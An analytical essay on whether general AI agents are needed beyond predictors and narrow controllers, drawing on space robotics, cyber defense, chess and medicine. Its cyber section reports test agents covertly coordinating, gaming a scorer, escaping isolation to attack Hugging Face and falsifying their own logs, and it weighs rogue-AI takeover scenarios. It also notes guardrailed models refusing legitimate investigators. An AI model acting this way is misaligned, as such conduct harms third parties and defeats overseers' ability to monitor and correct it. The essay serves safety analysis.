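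Narrow controllers fail in unexpected conditions. For two months in 2024, AutoNav could not drive at all because the ground was too rocky or sloped more than the 16 degrees its settings allowed. A team on Earth changed the settings and rewrote parts of the software. Later that year, the rover kept slipping on a hill that had looked easy, until planners had it drive sideways and backwards to firmer ground. Then it reached soil so featureless that it could not measure its own movement. Planners switched off the usual safeguard and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, because they knew from the rover's design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance.

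People solved these problems over days or months, from another planet, and a good predictor would have made it easier.

| Difficulty | Effect on human execution | Effect on a narrow controller |
|---|---|---|
| Long duration | Costs more labour | Little, apart from wear |
| Nobody present | Fails if the situation cannot wait for a signal and a decision | Little |
| Unforeseen situation | Manageable while people have contact and time | Fails if the response is outside its repertoire |

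A general agent is therefore still needed only if a rover or probe meets a surprise that its controller cannot handle, cannot contact people in time, and has no safe way to wait. These are nearly the same conditions as in collision avoidance, except that distance, rather than speed, keeps people from responding. Longer periods out of contact leave more time for surprises. If a probe has a 1 per cent chance each day of meeting a situation it cannot handle, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent over a month and 97 per cent over a year.

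### Under the ice and on a building site

A robot submarine surveying the sea floor beneath an Antarctic ice shelf is cut off from human help. Radio does not travel far through seawater, divers cannot reach it, and the ice keeps it from surfacing. It cannot wait long either, because its battery runs down. A narrow controller can follow a route, keep its distance from the ice and turn back when the battery reaches a set level. If the submarine gets wedged in a crack that nobody imagined, those rules may not free it. It would then meet all three conditions: no human can help, waiting is unsafe, and a narrow controller is not enough.

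A general agent might save a few such submarines. But without it the owners would lose only a machine and some data, and they have cheaper ways to prevent that loss. They can plan shorter trips, trail a fibre-optic cable to restore contact, or write a new rule for the next submarine.

Building a bridge takes far longer than a dive and brings many surprises, but people are on site. If workers digging a foundation find soft clay where the survey showed rock, they can stop while an engineer asks the predictor how the clay would behave under several designs. Work can resume a week later. If water seeps into the hole during the wait, a pump with a float switch, which is a very narrow controller, can keep it dry.

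If a five-year project meets two surprises a month and each takes half a day to decide, an agent that made every decision instantly could save up to 60 of about 1,250 working days. The actual saving would be smaller, because other work usually continues in the meantime. The owner may think it worth paying for, but the bridge can be built without it.

### Missions beyond contact

Rehm describes Interstellar Probe, a concept for a spacecraft that would travel hundreds of times the Earth's distance from the Sun within 50 years. A signal would take about 11 days to make the round trip at the farthest point, so people could not steer the spacecraft by reaction alone through any problem that doubled in less than about a week.

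A long radio delay matters less in interstellar space, because very little happens there. When Rehm wrote, Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, was 152 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and a radio signal from Earth took about 21 hours to reach it. Its operators have still managed it by command, and recently shut off an instrument to keep the spacecraft running. A spacecraft can also respond safely to faults that nobody has listed. When an unknown software bug struck Perseverance during a drive in 2022, the rover reset itself and went into standby until people restored it.

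An ocean beneath the ice of a moon such as Jupiter's Europa would be much harder to explore. Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI that might do this, imagines probes that melt through the ice and chart their own course in the water. It describes the difficulty fairly, noting that signals may take hours and that pressure, temperature and radiation would shorten a probe's life. If a probe had 48 hours of power, and sending a picture up through the ice and getting a considered answer took a day, people on Earth could make at most one or two decisions for it, and waiting would use up most of the mission.

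Some of the best responses might also be improvised. In February 2025 Perseverance drilled a core from a rock, and scientists wanted to examine the cuttings around the hole. But the cuttings lay in a steep cone, and the instrument could focus only within half a millimetre. The team noticed that a flat plate on the rover's arm, designed to sense contact with the ground, would also flatten the pile. They tried it four sols after the drilling and took the measurements two sols later.

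A narrow controller could have done part of this. A program that used a predictor to test possible arm movements might have discovered that pressing the plate down would bring the instrument into focus. But scientists had to decide that the cuttings were worth examining, and engineers had to judge the risk to the arm. A probe that decided for itself what to study, invented ways to study it and repaired itself would be close to a general agent, even though it could act only by moving its own body.

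Deep-space probes may still need a general agent, even with a trustworthy predictor available. They are also where such an agent could do the least damage, since a probe under Europa's ice can take few kinds of action and has nobody nearby to harm. Most of the danger would come earlier, while developers were training and testing the agent on Earth with the same broad abilities.

The evidence that space missions will need general agents consists mostly of engineers' forecasts. David Carrelli, who led much of the work on DART's guidance, told Rehm that future missions would "require more and more autonomy to be successful". A narrow controller gave DART the autonomy it needed. Nash and colleagues expect a lunar rover called Endurance to drive many kilometres through permanently shadowed regions with limited communication. They propose giving it the position-finding software that Perseverance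 now uses. No mission has yet failed because it lacked a general agent, though space agencies may avoid proposing missions that would need one.

The need for general agents in deep space is not urgent either. Postponing a Europa probe only delays knowledge that a later mission can still collect. A failed probe would mean losing money and perhaps a decade, but engineers can learn from the failure at their own pace. The most urgent job in deep space would be deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth, and the DART test suggests that narrow guidance can steer a spacecraft to one. Astronauts on Mars could carry a predictor with them and act on its advice without waiting for Earth.

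## Cyber defense and the threat of hostile AI agents

Unlike a rover's surroundings, a computer network may contain an opponent who looks for whatever its defenders have overlooked. In July 2026, a group of AI agents from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

### The July 2026 attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

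The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their joint effort went into fooling the program that scored the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The counts are approximate because METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read over a thousand long transcripts.

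The technical report from OpenAI and Hugging Face's own account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), give the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual network activity | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server | Staff take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials; testing resumes on 7 July |
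| 8 July | Agents in new runs reach the internet | None; OpenAI does not yet know |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flags the intrusion, and its staff shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
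| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags further agent activity | Staff stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model behind most of the attack |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, or about five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents reached internal systems and credentials. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

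Software detected the intrusion by connecting several weak alerts, which Hugging Face sorts with a language model, and people then stopped the attack. But noze reports that several tools produced warnings during the attack and that nothing connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

AI also helped with the investigation, which took a few hours when it would usually take days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. Guardrails that block dangerous-looking requests can therefore leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, who have no reason to use a model with guardrails.

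OpenAI's failure was mostly one of judgement. Its staff saw the first alert 14 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, ample time to stop the tests. They knew the agents were exchanging messages through a software server, but the incident managers did not understand what this meant. A trustworthy predictor could have estimated the chance that the next run would reach the outside world. People might not have thought to ask it, but a simple program can do so after every alert.

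### How fast intruders move

Most intruders are still people, often with AI tools. Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on how fast intruders move. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move onto a second machine. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports figures from Mandiant, Google's investigation business. KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) summarizes more than 750 cases.

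| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time for criminal groups (CrowdStrike) | about 48 minutes in 2024 | 29 minutes in 2025 |
| Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions (KBI Media) | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Median time before one criminal group passes its access to another (Kutscher) | over 8 hours in 2022 | 22 seconds in 2025 |
| Median time before the victim learns of the intruder (Kutscher) | 11 days in 2024 | 14 days in 2025 |

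The fastest breakout CrowdStrike saw took 27 seconds. The 22-second handover is less alarming than it looks, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so little remains to hand over. These companies also sell protection, and they see only the cases clients bring to them.

The last row supports the opposite conclusion. Many intruders stay hidden for long periods, with a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Defenders then have weeks to act but need to recognise faint evidence, a task suited to a predictor. They still need something that acts within seconds against intruders who move quickly.

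If breakout times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 29 minutes, the share of intruders still confined to the first machine after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/29). A person who takes 30 minutes to read an alert and disconnect the machine would stop 36 per cent of them. A person on duty who takes 5 minutes would stop 84 per cent, and a program that takes 10 seconds would stop more than 99 per cent. The same kind of delay made warnings inadequate in cars and fighter aircraft.

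### Three kinds of defensive work

Narrow controllers already block and isolate threats. A firewall blocks forbidden connections, and security software disconnects a suspicious laptop from the network or cancels a stolen password. These controllers choose from a short list of actions, which staff can usually reverse.

The main drawback of isolating machines automatically is false alarms, which a calibrated predictor helps to control. If *p* is the probability that an intruder is present, isolating a machine is worthwhile when *p* times the likely loss from an intruder exceeds the cost of isolation. For an office laptop, isolation might cost 100 dollars in lost work and an intruder 100,000 dollars, so the program should act at any probability above 0.1 per cent. For a bank's payment server, isolation might cost 1 million dollars and an intruder 5 million, so the program should act only above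 20 per cent. People set these figures in advance, much as a ship's captain switches a gun to automatic before an attack.

Attackers can look for ways around fixed blocks, a weakness that collision avoidance does not share. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another route.

Finding flaws is a question-answering task. A program can go through the code, ask the predictor how likely each part is to let an outsider in, and test the suspected flaws on a disconnected copy of the system. OpenAI recommends a broader approach, in which organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their defences. That may find more flaws, because an agent can combine several small weaknesses. However, ExploitGym was also an exercise in finding flaws, and it led to the attack on Hugging Face. A program that tests only what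 the predictor suggests, on a disconnected copy, has much less opportunity to launch such an attack.

Patching means changing software to remove a flaw. Software makers write the patches, and each organisation's staff test and install them. People do this work, and AI has greatly increased the amount of it.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. AI tools now find flaws faster and more cheaply. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, lists failures that month at Microsoft's email service, the US air traffic system, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network, all within about a week.

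Hurried patching probably caused some of these failures. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA made that connection themselves, and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some failures to patches for flaws that AI had found. Former security officials told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, that pressure to patch quickly raises the risk of downtime. But companies and agencies also attributed some failures to a network upgrade and a router. Sources told NBC News that there was no indication of an attack in the NSA's case.

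The number of patches alone could explain a lot. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, an organisation that installs 60 patches in a month has a 6 per cent chance of at least one such failure. With 1,200 patches, the chance is 70 per cent, even if its staff are as careful as before. If they test less because they are short of time, the chance is higher.

Defenders have good reason to patch quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks from January to June 2026 on flaws with published, working attack code, and found that 88 per cent came within 48 hours of publication. A team that tests every patch for a week will install many of them too late.

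A predictor can help the team decide which patches can wait. Suppose a patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage if staff install it immediately, and a 0.2 per cent chance if they test it for three days first. An outage costs 1 million dollars and a break-in costs 10 million. Installing the patch immediately has an expected cost of 20,000 dollars. For a server open to the internet, with a 3 per cent chance of a break-in during the three days, waiting has an expected cost of 302,000 dollars. For an internal machine with a 0.01 per cent chance, it is 3,000 dollars. The team should therefore patch the server immediately and test the patch before installing it on the internal machine. Since most machines are not open to the internet, the team could use such estimates to spread much of the work over weeks.

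An ordinary script can already install software on thousands of machines, starting with a few and stopping if they fail. A general agent could install 1,200 patches quickly, but that would not make an untested patch any safer. The main constraint is confidence that the patch works, which comes from testing and good predictions. Until the patch is ready, a narrow controller can block requests that would exploit the flaw.

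Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. Installing patches faster can't help when the attack comes first, so the defender has to find the flaw before the attacker does or limit what an intruder can reach.

The outages show that having people carry out cyber defense is expensive and unreliable, but not that it is impossible. People restored the services, usually within hours.

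### The argument for a defending agent

The strongest argument for building general agents is that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one. Bengio and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, although they would rather not build general agents. They warn that hostile people might turn a predictor into a dangerous agent, or that a state might use an uncontrolled agent as a threat. Bengio and colleagues add that regulations and treaties can reduce these risks but not remove them.

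The passage is short and leaves several steps unstated. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. Someone will build a hostile general agent or lose control of one.
2. That agent will act faster than people with a predictor can respond.
3. Defenses that people have prepared in advance will not hold.
4. A defending agent would be both trustworthy and strong enough to succeed.

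### Will anyone build a hostile agent?

The July attack makes the premise easier to believe because it happened without a hostile builder. The agents were pursuing a test score and harmed Hugging Face as a side effect. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to develop groups of agents deliberately.

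The best objection is that governments can prevent hostile agents from being built. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide, so a treaty could limit how much computing power anyone may use for training and let inspectors check. The treaty could forbid training general agents but still permit predictors, so people who want only a predictor would lose little.

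However, a treaty has to cover more than training. Anyone who has a capable predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Once someone publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, inspectors cannot recall them. The computing power a dangerous model needs will also fall as computers improve.

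A treaty can still be well worth signing. If it lowers the yearly chance of a hostile general agent from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance over ten years falls from about 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. But 10 per cent is too high to leave out of a defense plan. I would therefore focus on the remaining premises, since a hostile agent is likely enough to matter whatever governments do.

### Can people with a predictor keep up?

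An agent that attacks at machine speed will outpace people who approve each response. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also adapted, trying thousands of paths, most of which failed, and switching to new ones when something blocked them, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The successful path was hidden among the failures, and nobody could have reconstructed it by hand.

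The need for speed favours automatic defense, but not necessarily a general agent. The defender has only a few urgent actions to take: disconnect a machine, cancel a credential, stop a program, or restore a clean copy. A predictor that watches the whole network can connect weak signals, and a narrow controller can carry out the response within seconds. Although an attacker may need to try many methods to find a way in, the same response often works against many of them. Disconnecting a machine, for example, cuts off the intruder regardless of the method used.

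The July case partly supports this. The agents were up against ordinary companies with imperfect monitoring and nobody watching closely at the weekend, and people with AI tools still stopped them after about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. But these agents had a narrow purpose and did not try to destroy anything or to survive, and an agent that did would be harder to stop.

A hostile agent might also corrupt the evidence. METR found that agents in the July incident researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications. A trustworthy predictor that receives false records will still give honest answers, but they may be too uncertain to act on. Defenders can reduce this problem by sending records to a separate system where entries can be added but never changed.

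The premise is therefore correct about people without automatic defenses but doubtful about people who have set them up. It becomes stronger if the hostile agent works outside computer networks. The agent might persuade officials, hire unwitting helpers or order the ingredients of a weapon, and no short list of responses covers all of that. But many such plans take weeks because they depend on human helpers and physical deliveries, so human defenders have time to respond.

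### Will prepared defenses hold?

The need for an agent depends most on the premise, common among defenders, that they must close every gap while an attacker needs only one. A good predictor improves defenders' odds, because they can use it on their own code before attackers do, for as long as they like.

If a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, a predictor that finds each flaw with probability 0.99 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of finding them all. It misses at least one 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's main advice after the attack was to use several independent controls, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. With four such layers, each with a 63 per cent chance of a gap, the chance that all four have one is 0.63⁴, or 16 per cent.

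| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of a gap in one layer | Chance of a gap in all four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 0.008% |

Layers multiply the benefit of a better predictor, but the calculation assumes that they fail independently, which real layers seldom do. If one administrator's account controls all four, an attacker who steals it faces only one layer. Hugging Face described the weaknesses that the July agents exploited as familiar, including overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid too long. An ordinary security review could have found most of them.

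Hardening has limits. Hospitals and water companies run old software that is hard to replace, and somebody has to install every improvement. Mandiant's investigators traced 11 per cent of intrusions to phone calls in which attackers deceived staff, which better code does not prevent. A superintelligent attacker might also find kinds of flaws that the predictor does not look for, although a predictor of similar ability should know about most of them.

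If security barriers fail, defenders can still try to shut off the agent's access to computers. This is feasible inside one company but harder than it sounds. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything that used the models concerned, but on 29 July it found another version still running. An agent that had copied itself to strangers' machines in many countries would be much harder to remove.

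*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines three last resorts: a worldwide internet shutdown, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. Vermeer found that these options might well fail, and the first two would do enormous harm to everyone who relies on power and communications. His work supports the argument for building agents by suggesting that the world has no good response to a hostile agent that has already spread.

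It supports early preparation at least as strongly. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments and companies decide in advance how they will detect such an incident, whom they will alert and how they will contain it. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June but had no shared understanding of how serious it was. A rule to stop the test after any unexplained communication between agents would have delayed the work by a few days.

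### Could anyone trust the defender?

A defending agent would need to watch many systems, act without waiting for approval and perhaps break into computers that the hostile agent had taken over. The same abilities make a hostile agent dangerous. If the defending agent's designers got its goals slightly wrong, it would already have the access that an attacker would have to work to gain.

The July agents show one way this could happen. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had led some of them away from their assigned tasks, and METR describes agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Defending agents that share information could spread a mistaken aim in the same way, or a hostile agent could join their conversation.

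A trustworthy predictor would help here but would not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues want to ask it whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. The advantage is that it would not hide a weakness in the design, as an untrustworthy agent might. But it may be unable to answer, or may estimate a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and someone would then have to decide whether to accept that risk.

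An example with invented numbers shows how the four premises combine. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a hostile general agent appears, a 70 per cent chance that it then outpaces people, and a 40 per cent chance that prepared defenses then fail. Without a defending agent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 8.4 per cent. A defending agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would reduce that by about 5 percentage points. Building it makes sense only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe itself is below about 5 per cent.

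If hardening cuts the chance that defenses fail from 40 to 10 per cent, a defending agent lowers the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points. To be worth building, it must then be four times as safe as it would otherwise need to be. Every improvement in ordinary defenses therefore weakens the argument for a defending agent. But if governments neglect hardening, they may one day have to risk using a defending agent they don't trust.

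### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses the assumption that for any strategy a hostile AI could use, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one and gain comparable influence over the future. If people begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources and a hostile AI with 1 per cent, people should then keep about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then copy the winning strategy.

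If the assumption is true, people only need to match a hostile agent, not outdo it, and their head start will protect them. But Christiano is writing about people whose AI systems work for them, and he discusses many ways the assumption could fail, including the difficulty of building such systems. The question here is whether people who have only a predictor could also copy the agent's strategy.

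People could copy a hostile agent's slow strategies. A predictor can describe how the agent would invest money, develop technology or recruit allies, and people can do the same with far greater resources. They can't copy a strategy that depends on acting thousands of times an hour, except for the parts they hand over to narrow controllers.

Defenders who start with more resources than a hostile agent will eventually lose that lead if their resources grow more slowly. Suppose the agent starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every year, while everyone else's double every two years. The agent would catch up after about 13 years. People would have that long to find it, shut it down or speed up their own growth, so human execution might be sufficient for a decade and insufficient afterwards.

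Copying a hostile agent's strategy also protects people less when the strategy is destructive. An agent with 1 per cent of the world's resources might release a deadly virus, and people would gain nothing by releasing one too, because they need food and air and the agent does not. Defense against such an attack depends on vaccines, filters and controls on dangerous materials, which a predictor can help people prepare.

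### How the need depends on what others have

If nobody has a hostile general agent, a general agent built for defense has none to counter, and it may itself be the most dangerous system in existence. If criminals have agents like those of July 2026, hardened systems and faster automatic blocking will probably be enough, though general agents might save labor. If a hostile state or a runaway system has agents far more capable than any person, the prepared defenses may fail, and a defending agent may be the only system that can respond quickly and flexibly enough.

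Two rival states could therefore each build an agent only because the other might build one. The table gives hypothetical chances of catastrophe for one of the states.

| | The rival does not build | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state does not build | 2% | 12% |
| This state builds | 5% | 8% |

If the rival holds back, this state's risk is 2 per cent if it also holds back and 5 per cent if it builds. If the rival builds, this state's risk is 8 per cent if it also builds and 12 per cent if it holds back. "Neither builds" and "both build" are therefore both stable, but the first is much better for everyone. The outcome depends on whether each state can verify that the other has held back, so inspections help more than promises. A state that can't tell whether a rival's agent is for defense or attack will also tend to assume it is for attack.

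Companies face a similar problem when a competitor adopts agents, but their loss is usually financial. In security, if one group builds agents, everyone else may need them too, including people who would have been content with a predictor.

Inside their own networks, defenders can list the permitted actions in advance, so a narrow controller can take them. Defenders most clearly need a general agent to stop a hostile agent that is running on thousands of other people's computers, in countries that may not cooperate, but this is a fairly small part of cyber defense. Stopping such an agent requires finding the copies, dealing with the computers' owners, getting around new defenses and continuing as the agent changes its methods. People with a predictor can do this if the agent spreads over months. If it spreads in hours, they would have to rely on systems that can automatically disconnect large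 parts of the network, and on a prior agreement about who may order the disconnection.

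## Chess and medicine: what people add to machine advice

People defending a network or a ship often fail because the attack is over before they can respond. Other decisions allow plenty of time. A doctor can read a predictor's advice about a treatment, think about it overnight and reject it. The doctor has time to act on the decision, but may add nothing to the advice or make the result worse. Chess has the longest record of whether people improve on machine advice, because they have played with computer help since the 1990s and every game has a score.

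### From advanced chess to freestyle

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a match. From 1998 to 2002 some of the world's top players competed in León, Spain, with the help of chess engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves. In this format, known as advanced chess, the engine does the job of a predictor. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments on the internet let players use computers without restriction.

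In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen describes the human role in engine-assisted chess shrinking in stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by leaving most of the play to engines and choosing well among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings.

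*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from 2013, allows a partial check. It compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone in those years, using a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, compared with the roughly 50 expected if both groups had played equally well. They did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by average error size, though many of the best engine results came from games with more thinking time. People were therefore still contributing something in those years, but already not much as measured by average error size. The analysis pools the four years, so it can't confirm Branwen's date.

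Engines have since become much stronger than the best human players. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts them at about 3,600 on the Elo scale. The best people are a little above 2,800. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, so a person rated 800 points below an engine would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games.

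### Correspondence chess today

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. If a person with that much time can improve on an engine's advice, game results should show it.

Wins have almost disappeared from world championship finals in correspondence chess. In the 24th final, which ended in 2011, the champion won six of 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. The 2018 champion had three wins, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Jon Edwards took the 32nd title in 2022 with two, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. According to the results in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17.

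Nobody won a game in the 33rd final by playing better. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten of them due to the death of a former champion during the event. The ten players who received those points shared the title. By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws", according to the 2026 report of the same title (Tani, 2026).

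With 15 players, the 34th final has 105 games, so about 57 had ended. Together with the 126 draws before them, that makes about 183 games without a winner. If even 2 per cent of such games had a winner, the chance of that many draws in a row would be 0.98¹⁸³, or about 2.5 per cent. The unfinished games may include the hardest fought, so a few wins could still come.

Draws alone don't prove that people add nothing to the engine's play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, although nobody has proved it. *Is chess a draw?* (2026), by a strong correspondence player, argues that finding the draw is the real skill. If both players play well enough to draw, the result doesn't show whether the person or the engine was responsible.

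Edwards insists that people still matter and that the best players don't let their computers choose the moves. His main example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion. Edwards played a bishop move that engines rated as bad for days because it seemed to lose a knight. Four moves later, the bishop could capture a pawn next to the enemy king, and the attack won. Edwards recognised the pattern because he had written a book about that sacrifice. When he had the engine analyse the later position, its evaluation matched his. His contribution was a question that the engine had not examined, and Leonardo Ljubičić, the 28th champion, saw the work the same way. Fischer (2016), in *Better than an engine*, interviewed Ljubičić about how people use engines to play better than engines.

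That contribution has since shrunk too. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards explains that engines based on neural networks changed everything within about two years, and that the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. In his example, from the 2022 final, he spent 37 moves persuading his opponent to advance one pawn by one square. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

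To show that engines are essential, Edwards also reports that Russian players did badly in the last team Olympiad mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. Their skill had not changed, which suggests that results now depend more on the machine than on the player. A direct test would set an unattended engine against a champion using the same hardware. Edwards challenges sceptics to try it with a laptop, which would test the hardware as well as the person.

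### People and AI in experiments

Chess players use the best available engine, know its habits and have days to think, advantages that people in most other settings lack. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023.

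On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of whichever was better. The combination did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so the advice helped people, but they didn't use it as well as they could have.

The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people alone were better than the AI, but adding people lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. Someone who is good at a task is probably also good at seeing when the advice is wrong, whereas someone weaker than the AI will often override it when it is right. Combining people and AI also lowered performance in tasks that required a decision and raised it in tasks such as writing, though only about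 a tenth of the results involved creating anything and the gain there was uncertain.

Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation, made no significant difference. This is discouraging for anyone who expects calibrated probabilities alone to solve the problem. However, the experiments are weak evidence about a trustworthy predictor, because many used imperfect AI and participants who were new to it.

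Doctors show the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who used ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, which a busy doctor might not do, and a written case leaves out the work of getting the facts from a patient. Even so, the doctors who could consult GPT-4 missed most of the benefit of its advice.

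People also make the opposite mistake of following bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Unlike the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, the radiologists had the picture in front of them and time to study it.

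Dividing the work can do better than having a person review everything. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 105,000 women assigned at random to this method or a new one. In the new method, an AI scored each scan, one radiologist read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones with the AI's marks to help them. The new method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Radiologists still decided whom to call back, so this was human execution, with the predictor's advice guiding how they spent their time as well as their diagnoses.

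### Losing the skill

People can correct the predictor only if they keep the skill to do so. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

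| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-percentage-point fall has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. If it reflects lost skill, doctors working without AI would miss an adenoma in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

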